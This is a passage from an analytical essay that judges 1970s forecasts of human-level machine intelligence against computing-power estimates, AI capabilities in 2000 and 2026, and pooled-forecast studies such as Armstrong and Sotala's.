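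Hardware improved faster than Jastrow had expected, so slow hardware progress cannot explain why his forecast failed. Either the brain had much more computing power than he thought, or raw computing power was not enough to match human intelligence.

### How much computing power matches a brain

In the 1970s Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take a trillion operations per second, but he later raised that figure a hundredfold. In 2003 he called the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. An ordinary personal computer was 100,000 times too weak to match a brain by his new figure, compared with a thousand times by his old one.

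Joseph Carlsmith examined the question for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods was to count the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. He estimated that the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 such signals a second and allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. After considering other methods too, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

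Moravec's neuron estimate was lower mainly because he treated each neuron as a single switch. A neuron has thousands of synapses, so counting synapses instead can produce a much larger number. But many synapses may do little useful work at any moment, and a well-written program might achieve the same result with far fewer operations.

If $10 million bought a trillion operations per second in 2000, as Moravec forecast, and prices kept falling at a steady rate, the date for brain-equivalent hardware would depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power as follows.

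| Operations per second needed | Source of the figure | Date at tenfold every five years | Date at tenfold every eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Moravec in the 1970s | 2000 | 2000 |
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 2005 | 2008 |
| 10^14 | Moravec in 1998 | 2010 | 2016 |
| 10^15 | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 2015 | 2024 |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 2025 | 2040 |
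| 10^21 | Carlsmith's figure for an unlikely extreme | 2045 | 2072 |

Hardware would take twenty years at the faster rate, or thirty-two at the slower one, to grow from the bottom of Carlsmith's range (10^13) to the top (10^17). A single tenfold error matters little, but several together can move the date by as much as the entire forecast horizon of *The Endless Frontier*, about twenty-two years. Limiting the machine's price to $1 million would add another five years at the faster rate or eight at the slower one.

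The memory requirement is similarly uncertain. In 1998 Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. ASCI White had far more memory than he had thought necessary in the 1970s, but only about a seventeenth of his 1998 estimate.

### What the hardware can show about Moravec's method

Moravec's method combined a trend in prices with an estimate of the brain's computing power. He extended the price trend more than twenty years ahead and was off by perhaps two or three years, although he could not have known when supercomputer makers would switch to mass-produced chips. His worst price forecast started from the price of parts and added a sudden collapse to the trend. These results support using long price records to forecast prices, but one success with computers is weak evidence that other trends will last as long.

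The same machines provide almost no test of his estimate of the brain's computing power. ASCI Red reached the trillion operations per second he had called for, but it did not think. That could be because the brain does far more than a trillion operations per second, or because nobody knew how to write the program. Sandia's engineers used the machine to simulate nuclear weapons, which could not show which explanation was right.

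## What machines could do by 2000 and by 2026

By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no program could reliably follow a telephone conversation, and no robot car could cross a desert.

### Performance around 2000

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in New York, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, and grandmasters had helped IBM's engineers tune the rules it used to evaluate them. Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described had slowed progress in chess programs but had not prevented it.

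Computers still played the board game Go badly in the late 1990s. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about thirty in chess, so programs had too many possible sequences of moves to search. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best Go programs a head start of 29 stones and still won.

Simon had also predicted that a computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. The result may not be important enough to fulfil Simon's prediction, since few people outside one branch of logic had heard of the conjecture.

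Speech recognition had improved greatly since the hundred-word programs on Moravec's list. From 1997 people could buy a program with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words that took dictation at normal speed once it had adapted to their voice. Unrehearsed talk was much harder to transcribe. In March 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested programs on recorded telephone conversations, and the best one, from Cambridge University, got about a quarter of the words wrong. Microsoft later gave the same recordings to professional transcribers, who got about 6% of the words wrong in one half of the test and 11% in the other.

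By 2000, anyone with a web browser could get a free machine translation, and it was often good enough to show what a page was about. Soon afterwards, IBM researchers scored machine translations by how closely their wording matched that of professional translators. On 500 sentences of Chinese news, the best of three programs scored 0.09. A human translator who was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English scored 0.19, and a native English speaker scored 0.26. The gap between the programs and the human translators was large, although the score is only a rough guide because it measures similar wording rather than correct meaning.

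In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. In January 2000, at the Loebner contest at Dartmouth College, an annual competition based on Turing's idea, the judges were right about nine times in ten after five minutes. The organisers had offered a larger prize since 1991 for a program that judges could not tell from a person, and nobody had won it. These results also count against Jastrow's 1978 claim that people were already mistaking computers for humans in conversation.

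Driving shows how much the conditions mattered. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University van steered itself for about 98% of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its passengers worked the accelerator and the brakes. That was on roads with painted lanes. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles qualified, and the best of them covered a little over seven miles before it got stuck. (Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, so the failure of 2004 was a poor guide to what would come next.)

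Each of these systems did one job, whereas a person who plays chess can also explain a move, argue about it on the telephone and drive home. Connecting the programs could not produce this range, because they had no knowledge in common. For example, the knowledge of pawns that engineers built into Deep Blue was useless for working out what somebody meant by "they".

### How the forecasts did at their own dates

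| Forecast | Claim | Date | Condition | Verdict at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | None with the date | Wrong, even at the end of the range |
| Life, 1970 (disputed) | General intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | None | Wrong, but Minsky denied saying it |
| Moravec, essay of 1976 to 1978 | Machines that think as well as people begin to appear | 1986 to 1988 | Software keeps pace | Wrong; condition not met |
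| Moravec, *The Endless Frontier*, 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 | Somebody writes the right programs | Wrong if it means human-level; otherwise too vague |
| Jastrow, 1978 | Silicon begins to match the brain's compactness and reasoning power | 1990s | None | Wrong in general; right about reasoning in chess |
| Evans, 1979 | "Substantial and dramatic advances" in AI | 2000, give or take a decade | None | Too vague to judge |

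The forecast in Moravec's essay was conditional on software keeping pace, which it did not. The forecast would have failed even if software had kept pace, because the hardware was fifteen to seventeen years late in reaching the price he had named.

Jastrow deserves some credit, because Deep Blue was almost exactly the narrow machine he had described to Penthouse. He was wrong that it would be compact, since Deep Blue weighed more than a tonne. In his Time essay he had also promised much more than a chess machine, and its readers could not have known that he would settle for a narrow one.

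Evans's fourth prediction for 2000 could hardly fail, because Deep Blue and dictation software were substantial advances by the standards of 1979. His other three were easier to check. In 2000 people still bought printed books and newspapers in enormous numbers, paid for small things with coins and sent their children to schools with teachers. Dunham is more generous, pointing out that computers now pervade education and that nearly all large payments are electronic. That is fair for the 2010s, but the extra decade Evans had allowed himself ended around 2010, and print was not "virtually obsolete" even then.

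Evans did better with the gadgets and industries on his longer list, which had no firm dates. By 2000 the computer-games industry was flourishing and businesses ran on databases. A disc could hold a small library, and shops sold wrist monitors that showed a runner's heart rate. Robotic lawnmowers had been on sale since the mid-1990s. Communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe, as he expected, though not in China. Collision-proof self-driving cars did not exist, and neither a twenty-hour working week nor retirement at fifty had become the norm.

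Evans did not foresee the internet, and Dunham notes that he expected electronic messages to arrive through the family television set. He was often right about products that needed only cheaper chips, but usually wrong in predictions that depended on people changing how they worked or on machines understanding their surroundings.

### What AI systems could do in late 2026

By late 2026, a single language model could hold a conversation, translate, write software and prove theorems. In 2000, these tasks had required separate programs, if programs could do them at all. This progress made it hard to maintain Dunham's claim, in a 2017 post, that machines more intelligent than people "may still be as far away as ever". Dunham had kept the sentence when reissuing the post in December 2023.

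ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to measure what machines still lack. It is a set of small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, checked that people could solve every game. Early in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

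Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes down, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Many news outlets mistakenly compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model had scored on the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges making the same mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison between the two models is 62.7% with 7.8%. There is a case for using the 99.9% when comparing Astra with people, because human players also keep their train of thought between moves.

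With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. It still does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks.

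METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead times human experts on a range of software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

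Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a worker. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model managed tasks of three hours and six minutes at 80% reliability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but did worse when no computer could check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They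 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research topic, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

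### Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On the same day as METR's update, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Volunteers spent a day checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the Riemann Hypothesis and not a statement that merely looks like it. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, and the communities declared full confidence in it.

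It is less certain how much of the work was the machine's, because checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who thought of it. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had worked together for months but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also admitted that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Few mathematicians would volunteer that, which makes his account more believable. But he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and had recently gone public.

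If Claude did most of the work, Simon's prediction about an important theorem has clearly come true. He had predicted it would happen by 1967, so it was 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture was important enough, and at most 59 years late if it was not.

### Performance on ordinary work

Results from offices are much less impressive than those from tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own AI agents finish research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) and poor at writing the code that serves a finished model to users (25%). OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

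Naam relies heavily on these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that METR's curve greatly overstates how long a task AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. The numbers do look inconsistent. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on METR tasks about twelve hours long, while by October OpenAI's agents still succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

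However, METR chose tasks with a clear end and an automatic check, while OpenAI's researchers work in a huge private code base with colleagues, half-finished experiments and unstated preferences. A newly hired expert would also be slower there than on a self-contained exercise. Naam is probably right that the benchmark figures do not carry over to office work, but OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, which does not suggest that progress has stalled.

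Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that rank highest on the institute's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees.

Robots were further behind, but they had begun to do commercial work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The machine predicted in the Life quotation would read Shakespeare, tell a joke and grease a car. By late 2026 a language model could do the first two for almost nothing, but greasing a car was harder, as Moravec would have expected.

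### The dispute over whether human-level intelligence exists

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI when Astra came out, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Both run companies that profit if customers believe them. Specialists in Australia disputed OpenAI's announcement of an "AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). TNW quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as saying the evidence is still lacking.

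Two days after the Riemann proof, Elon Musk went further and announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model or offer evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

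NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes readers' replies to LeCun's comparison between machines and a seventeen-year-old learning to drive. One reader made the good point that the seventeen-year-old has had seventeen years of training. Another pointed out that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers. LeCun still has a point about learning, because a teenager has spent those years learning to see and move, but not training on the billions of hours of driving data he mentions. His examples matter a great deal if the definition of intelligence includes physical skill, but very little if it covers only intellectual work.

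Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, tried to settle the question using a narrower definition of AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines it as matching most experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs. He told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues.

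Mollick's verdict was "almost", and he calls it "Jagged AGI" because the model is far ahead of people at some parts of a task and well behind at others. His standard is well above ordinary adult ability in some respects, since many adults could not have started that business. It is also too low in another respect, because it leaves out so much of what people do all day.

Others think human-level systems are a year or a few years away and worry about what happens next. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027, much like the one Good described. Cotra, who works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in the same circle expect the worst dangers in a few years, not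 a few months.

Their most important new evidence is a METR study from early November. Four researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping to develop them. Anthropic blacked out the most important data, saying it would help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Cotra herself asked for far more and better evidence. Even if the figure is right, a doubling is far from an explosion, in which each improvement would quickly lead to a larger one.

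The specialists that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 expected AGI to take much longer. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events, gave 2047.

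These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% only around 2057. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different people. The survey closed months before Astra's release and the Riemann proof, and some of the panel may have changed their minds since.

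The panel's definition explains much of the gap between the 2050 forecast and the claim that "we're there". To qualify, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. No person could meet that standard, because no one is an expert in every such occupation. A system that met it would be much closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine than to an ordinary adult.

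Other definitions give earlier or later dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* explains that the definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics, which makes it harder to meet than one based on remote office work. But it does not require a system to work independently for long periods or to have new scientific ideas, so a system might meet it and still be unable to hold most remote jobs.

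In late 2026, machines probably do not quite match the intelligence of an ordinary adult. Their failures at the tasks of Epoch's employees and OpenAI's researchers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because most people would fail those tasks too. The better evidence is that the models could not be left to work alone. An ordinary office worker can carry on for weeks with occasional supervision and notice when something has gone wrong, while OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on tasks of a few hours. This comparison is partly a guess, because OpenAI gives no success rate for people on the same tasks.

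### How late the forecasts are

The size of the 1970s forecasters' error therefore depends on how human-level machine intelligence is defined. Brockman holds that it had arrived by September 2026, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggests that a more demanding version may arrive around 2050.

| Forecast | Date it named | Years late if AGI came in 2026 | Years late if it comes in 2050 |
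|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, essay | 1986 to 1988 | 38 to 40 | 62 to 64 |
| Good, 1970 | 1994 | 32 | 56 |
| Jastrow | 1999 at the latest | 27 | 51 |
| Moravec, *The Endless Frontier* | 2010 | 16 | 40 |

Good's error is larger than the table shows, because even the panel's AGI would fall short of his ultraintelligent machine.

Good expected to wait 24 years from 1970. On Brockman's view the wait was 56 years, a little over twice as long, and on the panel's median it will be 80 years, more than three times as long. Moravec's forecast was proportionally much further off. He expected a wait of about ten years, and the actual wait is roughly five times that on Brockman's view and seven times on the panel's median.

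Whether Jastrow was right depends mostly on what kind of machine he meant. If he meant the narrow specialist he described to Penthouse, Deep Blue fulfilled his forecast on time in 1997. If he meant a machine with a person's general reasoning, his forecast was at least 27 years too early, or about 51 years by the panel's standard.

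## Studies that pool many forecasts

The forecasts of Good, Jastrow and Moravec are too few to show whether forecasters in general make the same mistakes, so several researchers have collected as many forecasts of human-level machine intelligence as they could find. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018 and reports 19 known surveys, the earliest from 1972.

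A large collection of forecasts can reveal patterns that a single forecast can't, such as a tendency to favor certain time horizons or a difference between professions. But comparing forecasts requires reducing each one to a date, which discards most of what a reader needs to judge it. For example, a graph would show Good's ultraintelligent machine and Moravec's computer with the raw speed of a brain as the same kind of point, although Moravec's computer might not be able to think.

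### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the best-known collection in *How We're Predicting AI*. They did the analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute. Two MIRI researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Many were philosophical claims with no date, such as that computers can't think without bodies. The other 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

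Very few forecasters had stated a probability, so Armstrong went through the 95 and gave each a single year. His rules were:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded it down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the entry was a survey, he took the median expert's answer.
- If the forecaster described a machine below or above human level and gave no other date, he took the date as it stood.

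He read extracts and used his judgement to interpret phrases such as "during this century". These decisions can shift a forecast by many years. In 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive by the end of the century. Treating 2000 as the end date gives a horizon of 35 years, while taking the midpoint of a range from 1965 to 2000 gives a date of 1982 and a horizon of 17 years.

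AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reanalysis by a research project on the future of AI, raises a similar problem. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but Armstrong's rules could date their predictions fifty years apart. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explained that he had published a copy of the data without his own dates, and he encouraged readers to date the predictions themselves.

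Of the 95 forecasts, 34 predicted that machines would match human intelligence in 16 to 25 years. Experts made 21 of these (34% of their 62 forecasts), and journalists, writers and other non-experts made 13 (39% of their 33). If the forecasts had been spread evenly over the next fifty years, 20% would have fallen in any ten-year band. Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. They also mention a cynical explanation, that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to disprove during the forecaster's career.

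The experts often disagreed by fifty years, and the number of years they expected to pass before machines matched human intelligence looked almost the same as for non-experts. This fits earlier research showing that experts tend to do well at tasks they repeat often and whose results they learn quickly. Someone who forecasts human-level machine intelligence may wait decades to find out whether the date was right.

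Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed. The horizons were again similar, and the two researchers concluded that recent forecasters might well be making the same errors as their predecessors.

This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012 and so every forecast whose date had passed was a failure, however good its reasoning. Armstrong and Sotala had no successful forecasts whose horizons they could compare with those of the failures. In *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier post on the same data, Armstrong also found that no forecast from before the 1990s had a horizon of more than fifty years. Early doubters tended to say that AI was impossible, so he had no dates from them to plot.

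### Whether forecasters expect AI just before they die

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. If the law held for AI, forecasters would be choosing dates in the hope that machines would save them from death.

Sotala tested the idea on 55 forecasts for which he could estimate how long the forecaster would live. The predicted date fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death in only 12 of them (22%). About 17% would have fallen within that range if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death. In an earlier attempt with 37 forecasts, he found six (16%) within that range.

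AI Impacts used a different test of whether forecasters based their dates on when they expected to die. If they did, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits than younger ones. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was -0.017, practically zero.

These tests count strongly against Kelly's law, but not against the weaker idea that most forecasters expect to live to see machines match human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky, then 33, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime". A young researcher who predicts this will happen in twenty years also expects to live to see it, but may not have thought about death when choosing the date.

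### The reasoning behind the dates

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is more useful for judging Moravec than their count of horizons. Grind is work that more money and effort will reliably finish, and people are fairly good at predicting how long it takes. It is much harder to predict when an insight, meaning a new idea, will come. They gave the Riemann Hypothesis as an example and pointed out that mathematicians seldom predict when anyone will solve such a major problem.

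They found that many forecasters argued AI would arrive when computers reached the speed of the brain. This argument works only if the forecaster has also shown that AI requires just more computing power and no new insights. Moravec tried to show this by claiming that brute-force solutions already existed for most AI problems, but he did not name one.

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues turned from counting dates to studying five famous predictions in detail. Besides the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's criticism, they examined the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment meant to show that a program can follow rules without understanding anything. They extracted some testable predictions even from this, mostly criticisms of the AI work of Searle's time.

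Their fourth case was Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Volunteers checked his predictions and found them surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. The last case was Steve Omohundro's argument that general AI systems would develop certain dangerous drives. The researchers thought it was better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen.

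A study of five famous predictions concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that predictions based on explicit models are better than those based on judgement alone. Five cases chosen for their fame cannot establish either point, though both fit earlier studies of experts.

They also proposed testing forecasts that extend a historical pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's model does badly because it predicts the next technological revolution from the dates of earlier ones, such as farming and industry, which could easily have come at other times.

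Moravec's record of computer prices would pass about as well as Moore's law. His comparison of 300-million-year periods of brain evolution with thirty-year steps in technology would probably fail, because a war or a change in government funding could have shifted the timing of any step.

### Who is in the collection, and who is missing

AI Impacts cut the 95 forecasts to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results, entries that were not about general AI, and repeated forecasts by the same person less than ten years apart. It also added some that Wang and Potter had missed. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030.

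AI Impacts then worked out its own dates, taking the year by which each forecaster seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. It also divided the forecasters into four groups, separating people who worked on AGI from other AI researchers. These are its figures for forecasts made since 2000:

| Group | Forecasts | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
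| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The medians are about seventy years apart, which is hard to square with Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts look alike. The likely explanation is that each of their two groups mixed optimists with pessimists. Their experts included both AGI researchers and more cautious AI researchers, while their non-experts probably included both futurists and sceptical outsiders. Two mixtures can look similar even when the groups inside them differ greatly. (With only six people in two of the groups, the exact medians mean little.)

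AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that the groups differ because people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, and those who expect general intelligence soon are more likely to work on it. AI researchers also make most of the recorded forecasts, so a typical collection could be too optimistic by decades. But the data cannot rule out that AGI researchers know something others don't.

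The decision to publish adds another bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people prefer to say surprising things, and that someone who expects human-level machines in ten years has more reason to write a book about them than someone who expects them in a hundred.

Collectors can make this worse by recording only one side of an argument. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's side as a forecast but left out Kapor's.

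AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people to measure the effect of publication on forecasts. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates, so AI Impacts estimated that publication bias shifted forecasts by less than a decade.

The bias may have been larger in the 1970s. All six of the forecasts AI Impacts had from before 1980 had horizons shorter than 30 years, the median for the collection. The probability of that happening by chance is one in 2^6, or 1.6%. The specialists in Michie's 1972 survey gave a median horizon of between 42 and 50 years, at least 12 years longer than those published forecasts, although six forecasts and one survey are limited evidence.

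Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, which would make 75 in total, so it is probably a slip for 19.)

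The 65 forecasts are therefore much less independent than 65 separate opinions. The futurists read one another's messages, and Kruel asked everyone roughly the same questions. People close to MIRI also did the search, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the 1990s group. Muehlhauser thinks searchers with other contacts, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts. He had helped commission the collection, so he had no obvious reason to belittle it.

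Its coverage of the period after 1970 is very poor. It includes only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. Jastrow and Evans are both missing. Leaving out Evans is defensible, because he does not seem to have given a date for a machine as intelligent as a person. But Jastrow's absence is a real gap, because under Armstrong's rules his "1990s" becomes 1994, a horizon of 16 years, which would add one more forecast to the most common band.

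A reader of Armstrong's post noticed that the collected forecasts nearly stop between about 1978 and 1994. Jastrow published in Time in 1978 and Sinclair made his prediction in 1984, so the gap is at least partly due to where the searchers looked. It does not by itself show that people had given up predicting thinking machines after the field's disappointments. Three forecasts by two people, both working from trends in computer power, cannot show what people typically expected over twenty-two years.

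### Whether AI is "always twenty years away"

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The forecasts of Good and Moravec seem to bear this out.

| Forecast | Date named | Horizon in years | Between 16 and 25 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | 1979 | 20 | Yes |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 16 | Yes |
| Good, 1965 | By 2000 | 35, or 17 at the midpoint | Depends on the reading |
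| Good, 1970 | 1994 | 24 | Yes |
| Moravec, essay of 1976 to 1978 | 1986 to 1988 | 10 | No |
| Moravec, *The Endless Frontier*, 1978 | 2000 for hardware, 2010 for smart machines | 22 or 32 | Depends on the reading |
| Moravec, 1984 | 2004 | 20 | Yes |
| Moravec, 1988 (hardware) | 2010 at $10 million, 2030 at $1,000 | 22 or 42 | Depends on the reading |
| Moravec, 1998 (hardware) | 2020s | 26 at the midpoint | No |

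Four of the nine horizons clearly fall between 16 and 25 years. A generous reader could count seven, so the result depends heavily on the reader's judgment.

Four of the nine forecasts fall inside the band. If the nine were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 14% to 79%, which includes both the 36% in Armstrong and Sotala's collection and the 20% that an even spread over fifty years would give. But they are not independent, because Good and Moravec made them all and revised their own earlier dates. AI Impacts' ten-year rule would remove at least four of the nine. If we count only each man's first forecast, Good's is inside the band and Moravec's is outside it, and the interval for one out of two runs from 1% to 99%.

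If AI were always twenty years away, as the joke has it, a forecaster's predicted date would move one year later each year. Good's and Moravec's dates moved faster than that. In the eight years after 1962, Good's date moved 16 years later, so his horizon grew from 16 to 24 years. Moravec's horizon grew from 10 years in the essay to 20 in 1984 and about 26 in 1998, although by then he was forecasting cheap hardware.

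### How other forecasts for 2000 did

Forecasts of AI might have failed because AI is unusually hard to predict, or because people are bad at predicting any technology thirty years ahead. For comparison, *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how a panel of eight experts had graded the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that each expert scored every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and that a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication,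 the general use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, far more than in any other field. Kay (1998) had similarly argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that projecting the past pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and that electronics was the one large area where it would have underestimated progress.

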